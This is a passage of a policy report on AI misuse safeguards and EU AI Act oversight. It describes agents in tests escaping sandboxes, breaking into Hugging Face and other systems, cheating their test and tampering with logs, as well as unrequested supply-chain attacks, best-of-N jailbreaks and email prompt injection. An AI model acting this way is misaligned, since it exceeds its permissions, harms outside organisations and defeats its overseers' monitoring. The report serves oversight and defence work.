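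Distillation does not always work, either. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on successful solutions to hacking exercises that a precursor of o3 had produced. Neither this nor any other extra method it tried raised the model's score by more than four percentage points. The experiment was small, though, and a competitor could collect far more solutions.

General skills are harder to protect from copying. A rival could train a model on millions of answers to ordinary programming questions, which a filter for dangerous content would not block, and the resulting skill would also help with cyber-attacks. The provider has to look for signs of copying, such as unusual volumes of requests or groups of related accounts. The copy may fall below the EU's computation threshold because distillation needs relatively little computation.

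### How far behind are open models?

Even without copying, open models soon reach the level of earlier closed ones. Using an index that combines many tests, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gap of three months.

The lag is longer in cyber-attack skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page shows Z.AI's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a cyber index in October 2026. It also shows open models about seven months behind in September on a test of reasoning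 about furniture assembly.

The two organisations used different tests, so the October figure does not show that the gap has widened since July. All the estimates may also be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot prepare for. It concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that basis, a four-month lag could be seven or eight months. However, operators of private tests often run open models through outside hosts that may degrade performance, which could exaggerate the gap.

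The length of this lag affects how long hosted safeguards can limit access to a dangerous capability. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help in biology. If the four-to-seven-month lag also held in biology, an open model could reach that level between October 2026 and January 2027.

### When blocked users switch

Displacement can undo much of what hosted safeguards achieve. Suppose that 90% of harmful attempts go to hosted models, which block 90% of them. The other 10% go to an open model that blocks none. These numbers are invented, but they make it possible to calculate the share of attempts that succeed:

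S = h(1 − b) + c[(1 − h) + shb]

- S is the share of harmful attempts that succeed.
- h is the share that go to hosted models first (0.9).
- b is the share of those that the hosted models block (0.9).
- s is the share of blocked users who switch to the open model.
- c is the share of the tasks that the open model can do.

The first term covers attempts that get through the hosted safeguards. The second covers attempts on the open model by people who started there or switched to it.

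| Case | Succeed on hosted models | Succeed on the open model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody switches, open model equally capable | 9% | 10% | 19% |
| Half switch, open model equally capable | 9% | 50.5% | 59.5% |
| Half switch, open model can do 40% of tasks | 9% | 20.2% | 29.2% |
| No safeguards, open model can do 40% of tasks | 90% | 4% | 94% |

With the weaker open model, hosted safeguards reduce the success rate from 94% to 29.2%, even though half of the blocked users switch. With an equally capable open model, they reduce it from 100% to 59.5%. If every blocked user switched to that model, every attempt would eventually succeed, and the safeguards would only delay them.

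Better filters have less effect when switching is easy. If hosted models blocked 99% of harmful requests instead of 90%, success would fall from 59.5% to 55.5% with the equally capable open model, and from 29.2% to 22.7% with the weaker one. Keeping the 90% filter would reduce success more, to 19.1%, if the weaker open model could do only 20% of the tasks. Providers of hosted models cannot control how many tasks the open model can do, because that depends on what other developers publish.

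The calculation treats all attempts and users alike. Hosted safeguards prevent more harm than the percentages suggest if the open model fails mainly at the most dangerous tasks, and less if the most determined users are the most likely to switch to it. An attacker might also divide a task, sending harmless-looking parts to a strong hosted model and the rest to a weaker open one.

### What defenders can do with the time

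For a fixed set of tasks, the open model's 40% will rise as open models improve. With a lag of four to seven months, the advantage in the third row of the table may last less than a year. By then, new hosted models will be able to do other dangerous things, which the safeguards will need to cover.

In cybersecurity, the delay before open models catch up is useful if defenders get the hosted model first. Suppose a new hosted model can find flaws in hospital software at the start of January. Vetted defenders report the flaws, the manufacturer takes a month to write corrections, and hospitals take three more to install them, finishing by the start of May. If open models reach the same level in July, the flaws will have been fixed for two months. If the lag is only three months, attackers have all of April to exploit flaws that hospitals have not yet fixed. The Decoder's *open weight models now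 match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that the shorter gap gives defenders less time to prepare.

Biological defence is much slower, because a few months are not enough to develop new vaccines or equip hospitals for a pandemic. Wallace and colleagues call for broader investment in society's resilience, which would have to start well before an open model reaches the dangerous level.

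### The case for publishing weights

Defenders benefit from open models too. A hospital's security team can run one on its own computers, adapt it, and examine confidential records without sending them to another company. Legitimate users can also switch to an open model when a hosted model's filter blocks them by mistake. A bank with its own copy of an open model would not have lost service when Fable 5 was suspended.

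Tse and colleagues also emphasise the value of outside scrutiny. Some research on how models work requires direct access to the weights, and independent researchers can check a developer's claims only if they have the model. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 allowed such research on a model close to the frontier. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models for the same reason.

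Open models also reduce dependence on a few large companies. A small firm can build on an open model without paying to train its own, and speakers of languages that the big providers neglect can adapt one. Tse and colleagues mostly list these benefits without measuring them, and Z.AI has a commercial interest in the argument. But the benefits are real, and for the great majority of models they probably outweigh the small amount of help an attacker would gain.

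The case for open release is weaker if a worst-case test shows that a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, because a single successful attack could kill a great many people. Small firms and researchers can still get many of the benefits from a less capable open model. Tse and colleagues accept that developers of open models need a wider margin of safety before release, because they cannot add most safeguards later.

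Casper and colleagues recommend more research on releasing models in stages. A developer could first offer hosted access, watch for unexpected uses and improve the model's safeguards, and then publish the weights only if the results were good. This would delay the benefits of openness by some months, but until then the developer could still decide against publishing the weights.

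## Can a provider see and stop harm after its model is inside other products?

A developer that offers hosted access before publishing a model's weights can watch for unexpected uses. How much it sees depends on whose computers run the model and what the customer's contract allows. Under some arrangements, the developer stores a month of prompts and answers, while under others a cloud company stores them or nobody does.

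Suppose an attacker asks a hosted model for code that exploits a flaw in a hospital's remote-login software, and the request gets past the filters. Somebody may still notice the request afterwards and cut off the attacker's access.

### One request by four routes

**The provider's own app.** If the attacker uses the Claude app, he deals directly with Anthropic, which can ban his account. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps consumer chats until the user deletes them, then removes them from its back-end systems within 30 days.

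**The provider's interface for developers.** The attacker might instead use a product that a software company built on the provider's API. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API traffic for up to 30 days to detect abuse, which may contain prompts, answers and classifier results. Anthropic also deletes API traffic within 30 days, but its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* allows it to keep flagged content for up to two years and classifier scores for up to seven. Either provider can close the software company's account, but this would also cut off the product's innocent users. To stop only the attacker, the provider needs the software company's help or some way to tell the product's users apart.

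**A third-party cloud.** Many firms rent models through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and each cloud has different rules. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, explains that its Bedrock service runs models in accounts that the models' developers cannot enter, so the developers cannot see prompts or answers. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may read whatever the classifiers flag. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only flagged traffic. Amazon shares none of this stored content with the developers, so Anthropic depends on Amazon to notice an attacker and suspend the account.

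This arrangement is recent. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that customers could use the model only if they let Amazon send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, where people might review them. AWS now labels that setting "legacy".

On Microsoft's Foundry service, who reviews flagged content depends on the model. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models itself and gives OpenAI no access to prompts. If Microsoft's monitoring finds signs of abuse, its authorised employees may read a sample, and for models deployed in the European Economic Area those employees must be located there. Microsoft says that Anthropic operates Claude and processes the data. InfoQ (2026) reports that automatic safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic's safety reviewers, even when Claude runs on Microsoft's computers.

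Google's terms are harder to interpret. Google Cloud logs all traffic to the Claude Fable and GPT Astra models for up to 30 days. Google and the models' developers run automated checks on this traffic, and Google employees may read flagged prompts. The terms require customers to share Fable 5 data with Anthropic, but Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the retained data is stored in Google's cloud. The two could be consistent if Anthropic runs its checks there, but a bank should get a written explanation before signing.

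**A customer with a no-retention agreement.** Some business customers negotiate *zero data retention*, which means the provider discards prompts and answers after processing them. These customers must apply to OpenAI for approval and are responsible for their users' compliance with its rules. Automated checks still run on each request, and OpenAI can act against the account. But if a check misses the hospital request, nobody at OpenAI can read it later. One exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for review under any agreement.

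| Route | Record of prompts and answers | Who may read it | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude app | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's API, default terms | Up to 30 days | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Fable 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock, default terms | Up to 30 days, held by Amazon | Amazon, if flagged | Amazon |
| OpenAI model on Microsoft Foundry | A sample, if there are signs of abuse | Microsoft | Microsoft |
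| OpenAI's API, zero data retention | None at OpenAI | Only the customer, if it keeps its own logs | OpenAI |

An attacker can send half of his requests through a provider's API and half through Amazon. Neither company would then see the whole operation unless they shared information.

### What a single request does not show

Anthropic's main argument for keeping data is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. One example is *best-of-N jailbreaking*, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one works. If each of 300 variations had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.995^300, or about 78%. Reviewing all 300 requests together gives much better evidence of an attack than checking them one at a time, which treats the failures as unrelated and misses the success.

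OpenAI acknowledges the same weakness in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), where it explains that its existing checks for no-retention customers evaluate each interaction separately. It adds that a log can also reveal an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop.

Human reviewers are useful because serious misuse is rare. If 100 of 10 million conversations are harmful, a classifier that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest will raise about 5,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in fifty will be correct. Without people to check the flags, the provider must ignore many of them or suspend many innocent customers. Microsoft lets some customers opt out of human review but warns that detection may then be less accurate.

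Many of the conversations a reviewer would read are confidential. InfoQ quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Anthropic's models on Foundry because of how they handle data. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 in June while its lawyers examined the retention rule, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*, which cites press reports. Strict monitoring may therefore push careful customers towards models that are monitored less. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can keep using older Claude models without retention.

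Both developers have designed a compromise in which the customer stores the data and the developer's software searches it for patterns. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Anthropic's version, on which the company consulted more than 100 customers. A bank, for example, can keep its logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Automated systems look for signs of serious misuse, such as the development of cyber-attacks or the use of stolen passwords, and send their alerts to the bank. Anthropic's staff need not read anything. Until this system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models without data retention, and on Amazon this option lasts until the end of 2026.

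In OpenAI's version, the customer receives the full alert, but OpenAI also receives its category and severity, which can be enough to justify closing an account. This matters most if the customer is the attacker. A bank has good reason to investigate an alert about a stolen password, but a criminal who rents a model through a front company would delete the alerts. Careful vetting of customers can reduce this risk, though it cannot rule out a dishonest employee.

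As a stricter measure, OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention for a specific customer and model, with written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk. Its staff may then read whatever the classifiers flag. The notice keeps customers from being surprised by the change, but it may also give a dishonest one time to leave.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Monitoring can catch a sophisticated attacker, but possibly only after some victims have been harmed. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a spying operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. The attackers used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations around the world. According to The Hacker News (2025), the targets included technology companies, banks, chemical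 manufacturers and government agencies, and some of the intrusions succeeded.

In Anthropic's account, as summarised by the law firm Paul, Weiss, a group posed to Claude as a cybersecurity firm carrying out defensive tests. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work by itself. The lie worked because security firms do ask for this kind of help, and the model could not check whether the targets had agreed to a test. A list of 30 unrelated targets would look more suspicious than any one request.

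Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies and other companies. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that it also added classifiers to detect similar abuse. The notices gave victims a chance to respond, but a ban does not recover stolen information, and the attackers could open new accounts or use another model. Anthropic warned that people could exploit other models of similar ability in the same way.

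The account warrants caution because Anthropic held the logs, investigated the case and wrote the report. The report also advises defenders to adopt AI, which Anthropic sells. The figure of 80 to 90% depends on what one counts, since choosing the targets takes few steps but may be the most important decision in the operation. None of this makes the report false, and it includes the unflattering admission that spies had fooled Claude. But the campaign can be called the first of its kind only in the sense that it was the first anyone had detected and disclosed.

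The same problem affects attempts to measure misuse from such reports. An online inventory of threat research attaches one group label to the November 2025 report and 37 to Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026. The increase could reflect more attacks, better detection or a broader report. Finding 37 groups would imply a total of about 41 if Anthropic caught nine in ten, but 370 if it caught one in ten. The reports are good evidence that monitoring finds real attackers, but they cannot show what share it finds.

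Some of the misuse Anthropic has since seen involved credentials stolen from business customers. If a thief uses a bank's credentials, the requests look to the provider like the bank's own. The bank may be able to tell the difference, because it knows which of its employees were working at the time.

### What the provider needs to hear from its customers

Much of the evidence of harm never passes through the model. The provider may see a bank's agent request a transfer, but only the bank learns that the money went to a thief. The provider can correct a fault in the model only if the bank or its software supplier reports it.

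The AI Act does not require the bank to tell the model's provider about the theft, though banking or data-protection law may require it to tell an authority. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen existing information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers. They doubt that requiring providers to disclose information can solve the problem of responsibility being divided among so many firms.

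The bank also has reasons to keep quiet. A report may alarm its customers, help someone sue the bank, or reveal that its permissions were too broad. If an employee misused the model, the report could lead the provider to suspend the bank's account. Samwald and colleagues try to reduce such fears in the EU's Code by stating that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. But only model providers sign the Code, so this does little to reassure the bank.

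Samwald and colleagues observe that information about an incident's causes is often scattered, and may be lost or overwritten before the provider learns of the incident. Suppose the bank's agent starts leaking account details on 1 March and the bank notices on 15 April. Under a 30-day retention limit, the provider will have deleted the first two weeks of traffic, except anything a classifier flagged. With zero retention, it will have no record of the traffic. The bank should therefore keep its own logs for longer than the provider does.

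A useful report may also contain confidential information. The agent's conversations include customers' financial details, and its instructions may be the software company's most valuable work. Customers told Anthropic that many of them must follow rules on who may see legally privileged documents or drug safety reports. The AI Office is legally required to protect the confidentiality of what providers send it under the Code, but a bank that writes to a model's developer has to rely on its contract for that protection.

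Much of this conflict is avoidable. To find a fault, the provider mainly needs the model version, the time, the sequence of tools the agent used and a description of what went wrong. The bank can send these without names or account numbers, and hand over the full conversation only if the provider cannot reproduce the failure. The contract should set this out in advance, because a bank in the middle of an incident will probably follow legal advice to share nothing.

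### What only the deployer can add

Suppose a fraudster sends the bank an email with hidden instructions to pay him €5,000, and the agent reads it. The provider may have trained the model to ignore such instructions, but it doesn't know whom the bank normally pays. The bank and its software supplier can add four safeguards of their own:

- **Narrow permissions.** The agent's credentials allow it to read emails and prepare payments, but not to add a new payee.
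- **Isolation.** The agent runs on a machine that can connect only to the systems it needs, so it cannot send account data to an unknown address.
- **Human approval.** An employee must approve any payment above a set amount.
- **Logs.** A separate system, which the agent cannot alter, records each action.

The cloud companies sell tools for most of this. According to StorageReview, firms that run Astra on Foundry can give agents limited credentials, require human approval before high-impact actions and log what the agents do. Microsoft cautions that its controls do not eliminate risk and that customers remain responsible for choosing and configuring them. In a Google Cloud guide to agent security, Kannan, Sizemore and Herriford advise builders to treat every language model and tool as a possible route for an attack. This is sound advice because an agent that has read a hostile email may pass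 the email's instructions on to the next agent.

The software company can also monitor its own users. AWS recommends extra checks on what people type to identify problematic users or patterns early, and regular monitoring for changes in how they use the product. The software company is better placed to do this than the provider, because thousands of users may reach the provider through a single account.

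There are few measurements of how much these layers help. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, the written instructions on when to ask for approval prevented about 81% of GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions, but only 37% of Astra's.

### When two layers fail together

A bank might hope that two safeguards which each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1%. The general rule is:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

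In this invented example, A is the model's refusal training and B is a filter that the bank adds. The second probability is 10% only if B is no more likely to fail on the attacks that beat A than on any others. In one case, the filter works completely differently from the model. In the other, the bank has built the filter on the same model, so wording that gets past one usually gets past the other.

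| Out of 1,000 attacks | Different kind of filter | Filter built on the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Get past the model's refusals | 100 | 100 |
| Would get past the filter if it were used alone | 100 | 100 |
| Get past both | 10 | 80 |

The two filters look equally good when the bank tests them separately, since each misses 100 of 1,000 attacks. But the second lets through eight times as many of the attacks that also beat the model. The bank can discover this only by testing both layers together, preferably with attacks that have already beaten the model.

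OpenAI's figures suggest that real layers overlap in this way. The instructions reduced Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%. If they had worked as well as they did with GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate would have fallen to about 1.3%. The likely reason for the difference is that the model itself has to follow the instructions. Once training has removed the easier mistakes, those that remain may be ones where the model does not identify the transaction as needing approval. Other explanations are possible, since the figures compare two models in one set of tests.

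A payment limit in the bank's own software, outside the agent, still holds when an attacker's email fools the model. If 80 attacks succeed and each takes €5,000, the bank loses €400,000. With a limit of €500 per fraudster, it loses at most €40,000.

Human approval can be almost as independent, but only if the employee sees information that doesn't come from the agent. If the agent writes the summary the employee reads, it may describe a fraudulent invoice as a routine bill. The bank should show the payee and the amount directly from its payment system. It should also give different people control of the limit, the approvals and the logs, because otherwise a thief with one administrator's password could disable all three.

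## What do the incidents of 2026 show about where the risk arises?

In the best-documented incidents of 2026, agents that developers were still training or testing used or broke into other organisations' computers without anyone telling them to. No deployer could have prevented this, because a deployer's controls, such as a bank's payment limits, only restrict the agents it runs. The incidents are therefore good evidence for a duty on providers. But some of the models had never been released, and it is disputed whether the AI Act applies to a model at that stage.

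### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. The other was a research model that the company did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that they would not limit the models' performance in the tests. It relied on *sandboxes*, isolated computing environments, to contain the models.

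The technical report that OpenAI published in August traces the problem back to May:

- **8–13 May.** Some agents in training received tasks that they could not complete without files from outside. One tried to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied software to the sandboxes, and failed. Others began leaving each other notes there.
- **26 May.** By this date, agents had found a way onto the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at around the same time.
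- **27 June.** A security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the cyber test and advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- **5 July.** After an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service. They shut it down and blocked the flaws they had found. Testing resumed two days later.
- **8–13 July.** Agents rebuilt their message board and got out through a different flaw. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and used them to get into the company's live systems.

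The agents were looking for material that would help them pass their test. They ran commands on 41 of the units that process Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and went to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its models on 20 July and announced this the next day, 74 days after the first agent had tried to get out.

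Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents found a way to cheat on the entire test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheat and tried to tamper with logs. Six days is short for a case of this size, and The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine the root causes of such incidents, which could take weeks or months.

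OpenAI believes that the guardrails in its commercial products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, customers' agents were supervised more closely than the agents in OpenAI's own laboratory. The company had a good reason to switch off filters that would block the answers it wanted to measure, but much less reason to run the agents without a monitor, which can watch an agent and raise an alarm without changing the result.

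Fixing individual flaws was not enough either. Küsters, of the think tank cep, points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that a model trained on the earlier messages rebuilt the board within two days of its removal.

### The other cases

After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the review found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' live systems. A configuration mistake had left the test environments connected to the internet, and the models got in through weak passwords or pages that required no login. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the faulty evaluations went back to April and that a malicious software package published by one model ran on 15 systems.

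OpenAI's agents had also been using a little-visited German wiki as a message board. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. The agents left results, links and answers for later agents, and some tested the site for security flaws. Another group of outside researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May.

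| Date (2026) | Model | Run by or for | Barrier that failed | Who was affected | Time until disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model | OpenAI | The sandbox, after staff had missed earlier warnings | Hugging Face | 10 days from the start of the break-in |
| From April | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model | Anthropic | A wrongly configured test environment | Three organisations | At least three months for the earliest case |
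| 11 May–2 July | OpenAI agents | OpenAI | Monitoring, which did not detect the activity | A German wiki, with no measurable harm shown | 117 days from the first edits to OpenAI's confirmation |
| May | OpenAI agents | OpenAI | Disputed | RubyGems, with no confirmed harm | About four months |

The Hugging Face case became public quickly because the victim noticed the intrusion. The other three took months to come out, two of them through outside researchers.

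In June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) lists this case among the company's agent incidents. Google's Gemini and a Meta model were also involved in incidents during tests run by Irregular, an outside contractor.

### Who could have acted?

Nobody had built the research model into a product, so there was no downstream provider or deployer to restrict its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol had customers, but they were not involved in the test and could not see it. Only the people running the test could have stopped the incident where it began.

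The victims could have made the break-ins harder, for instance with stronger passwords, but an agent on the open internet can look for weak passwords at a very large number of organisations. Isolating one test environment is far cheaper than securing all of them, so by Calabresi's reasoning the duty should fall on the developer.

The incidents also involved companies that the usual picture of the value chain leaves out. OpenAI's agents escaped through a service that ran on software from another company, JFrog, and exploited previously unknown flaws in that software. A testing contractor such as Irregular decides how well the test environment is isolated, even though it does not sell the model, modify it for customers or build a product on it. In practice, the model's provider would have to set requirements in its contracts with such contractors and check that they meet them.

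The public record probably overrepresents laboratory cases relative to incidents further down the value chain, so it does not show that most systemic risk arises in laboratories. Developers keep detailed records of their tests, and after July they had a strong reason to go back through them. A bank whose agent does something odd may not recognise it as part of a wider problem, and it has reasons to keep quiet.

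### Why these cases give no rate

There is not enough data to estimate how often agents break out across the industry, because neither the number of breakouts nor the number of test runs is available. Anthropic's review comes closest to providing these figures, with three cases in about 140,000 runs, or roughly one in 47,000. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere between about one in 16,000 and one in 226,000. This range assumes that the review found every case and that the runs were independent. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

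Agents that share what they learn are not independent, so the Hugging Face attack can count as one incident in a week of testing or as misbehaviour by 700 of 1,200 agents. The two counts give very different impressions. A rate from one laboratory also would not apply to another, which may use different models, isolate them better or give them easier tasks.

Controlled experiments have a known number of runs. In one set of tests in 2026, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, meaning steps the agent had no permission to take, across 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). If the runs were independent, the true rate for those tests could plausibly be between about 4.5% and 14%.

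AISI also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated environment with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off (*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, The Next Web, September 2026). In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that others will install. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside Astra's task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

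This result is surprising because Astra had tried to get around barriers much less often than Sol in OpenAI's own test. One possible explanation is that AISI's figure counts completed attacks. Sol may have tried more than 6.3% of the time but lacked the skill to succeed. If so, a more capable model can do more damage even when it misbehaves less often.

The supply-chain test supports the argument for acting upstream, because the behaviour appeared in a model that no customer had yet modified or built into a product. But neither AISI result shows how often a bank's agent would misbehave with its filters on.

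### Does EU law cover a model under test?

Article 55(1)(b) of the AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. An agent that escapes during a test seems a clear example of a risk from development. But Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model is on the market.

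Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, supports both sides. It states that a provider's duties apply once its model is on the market. The recital exempts models that a company uses only for minor internal processes, but adds that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant duties. It also excludes models that a company uses before release for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. A developer whose engineers rely on an unreleased model for everyday programming might therefore have duties for it, while one that only runs experiments on the model has a better case for the exemption.

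The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this exclusion applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be contained. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. OpenAI never meant to try out its agents on Hugging Face, so the definition fits poorly. But it would be strange for a developer to keep an exemption for laboratory work after its agents had left the laboratory.

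Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face case. Küsters thinks the case probably falls outside the reporting rules, which he reads as applying only to models on the market. Some of the lawyers cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) think the exemption places testing outside the Act. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI did have to report the case, but that future incidents may not be covered by the duty. Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reports that a Commission official said the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

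The stronger argument is that the Act applied to GPT-5.6 Sol. The exemption covers only work done before a model is on the market, and the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, noted that Sol was already on sale in Europe. Sol's agents played a smaller part in the attack, but one of them also ran code on Hugging Face's systems.

It is less clear whether OpenAI had duties for the research model. If the model came from the same large training run as a product on the European market, the two could count as parts of one model's lifecycle, and OpenAI's duties for the product might extend to it. If it did not, and OpenAI never planned to release it, the company has a good argument that it had no duties for the model. An unreleased model can do as much damage as a released one, so release is a poor basis for deciding which models the law covers.

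Küsters suggests that the Commission clarify, in the Code or in guidance, how developers should report serious incidents that occur during testing before release. He points to aviation, where accident investigators also look into test flights. Guidance would be quick, but it could not override an exemption in the Act. If the EU's Court of Justice read the exemption in Article 2(8) broadly, only legislators could close this reporting gap.

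### Was the AI Office told?

The duty to report covers only "serious" incidents. The Act's definition includes deaths and serious damage to property but does not mention break-ins to computer systems. The Code does mention them, and sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious ones.

OpenAI has signed the Code. By its own account, it concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably behind the Hugging Face attack, so its first report was due by 25 July. According to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, Commission officials told Reuters that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their incidents before going public, which for OpenAI means by 21 July. If this first notice contained what the Code requires, OpenAI met the deadline.

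The five-day reporting period arguably began earlier, on 5 July, when OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. If that was a serious breach, a report was due by 10 July, the day before the agents got into Hugging Face's live systems. Writing the report might not have stopped them, but it would have forced somebody to ask what the agents were doing.

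The Next Web reported that Brando Benifei, one of the members of the European Parliament who led its work on the Act, complained that Brussels had learned of the attack from a company blog post. This is hard to reconcile with what the Commission officials said, unless he meant that Parliament and the public had learned of it that way. His complaint still points to a real weakness, because the Commission depended on OpenAI to tell it what had happened. Hugging Face had detected the attack on its own but could not tell whose agents were responsible.

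Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the hijacking of the German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* states that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that it had. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published later in September, states that the company had not. In the words ABC Color quotes, Regnier confirmed receiving "an incident report" from OpenAI but did not name the incident, which may explain the disagreement. He declined to say when the report had arrived.

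A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. OpenAI says its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit a security flaw. Euractiv infers that the company may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, which may well be lawful, since nobody has shown that the agents did any damage. But on 8 May, one of OpenAI's agents tried and failed to reach the internet from its sandbox, and by 26 May others had succeeded. A regulator that hears only about successful attacks will miss such warnings, and none of the Code's reporting deadlines applies to a failed attempt that causes no harm.

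## Do providers do what the duties ask, and can regulators check?

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information and access to a model without waiting for the provider to report a problem, and the Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the EU market. As far as the public record shows, by late November the Commission had used only the power to demand information.

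### Who has signed the Code

The European Commission publishes a list of signatories, which it updates as it confirms signatures.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the Code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Bria AI, Almawave, AI Studio Delta, Open Hippo |
| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI |
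| Not on the list | Meta, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.AI and Xiaomi |

The safety chapter has little practical effect for most of the 21 full signatories, because they have no systemic-risk model. xAI has accepted only the safety chapter, so it must find other ways to show that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

Meta and the Chinese developers must show compliance in their own way for any systemic-risk model they offer in the EU. They can choose the format and set their own risk levels, but they still need test results, an argument that their safeguards are sufficient, a working system for reporting incidents, and evidence that they protect the model against theft.

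These duties are harder to enforce against a developer that publishes its weights from outside Europe and sells little there. The Commission could order it to withdraw the model, but copies already downloaded would keep working. Still, the Chinese firms have not ignored the Commission. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president, said in October that some of them had received questions about safety or copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. A month later she said that all the leading companies had replied to the safety questions.

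### What the Commission can do

The Commission's powers over model providers are in four articles of the Act, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, summarises:

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or have others evaluate it, and demand access for this |
| 93 | Order a provider to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
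| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

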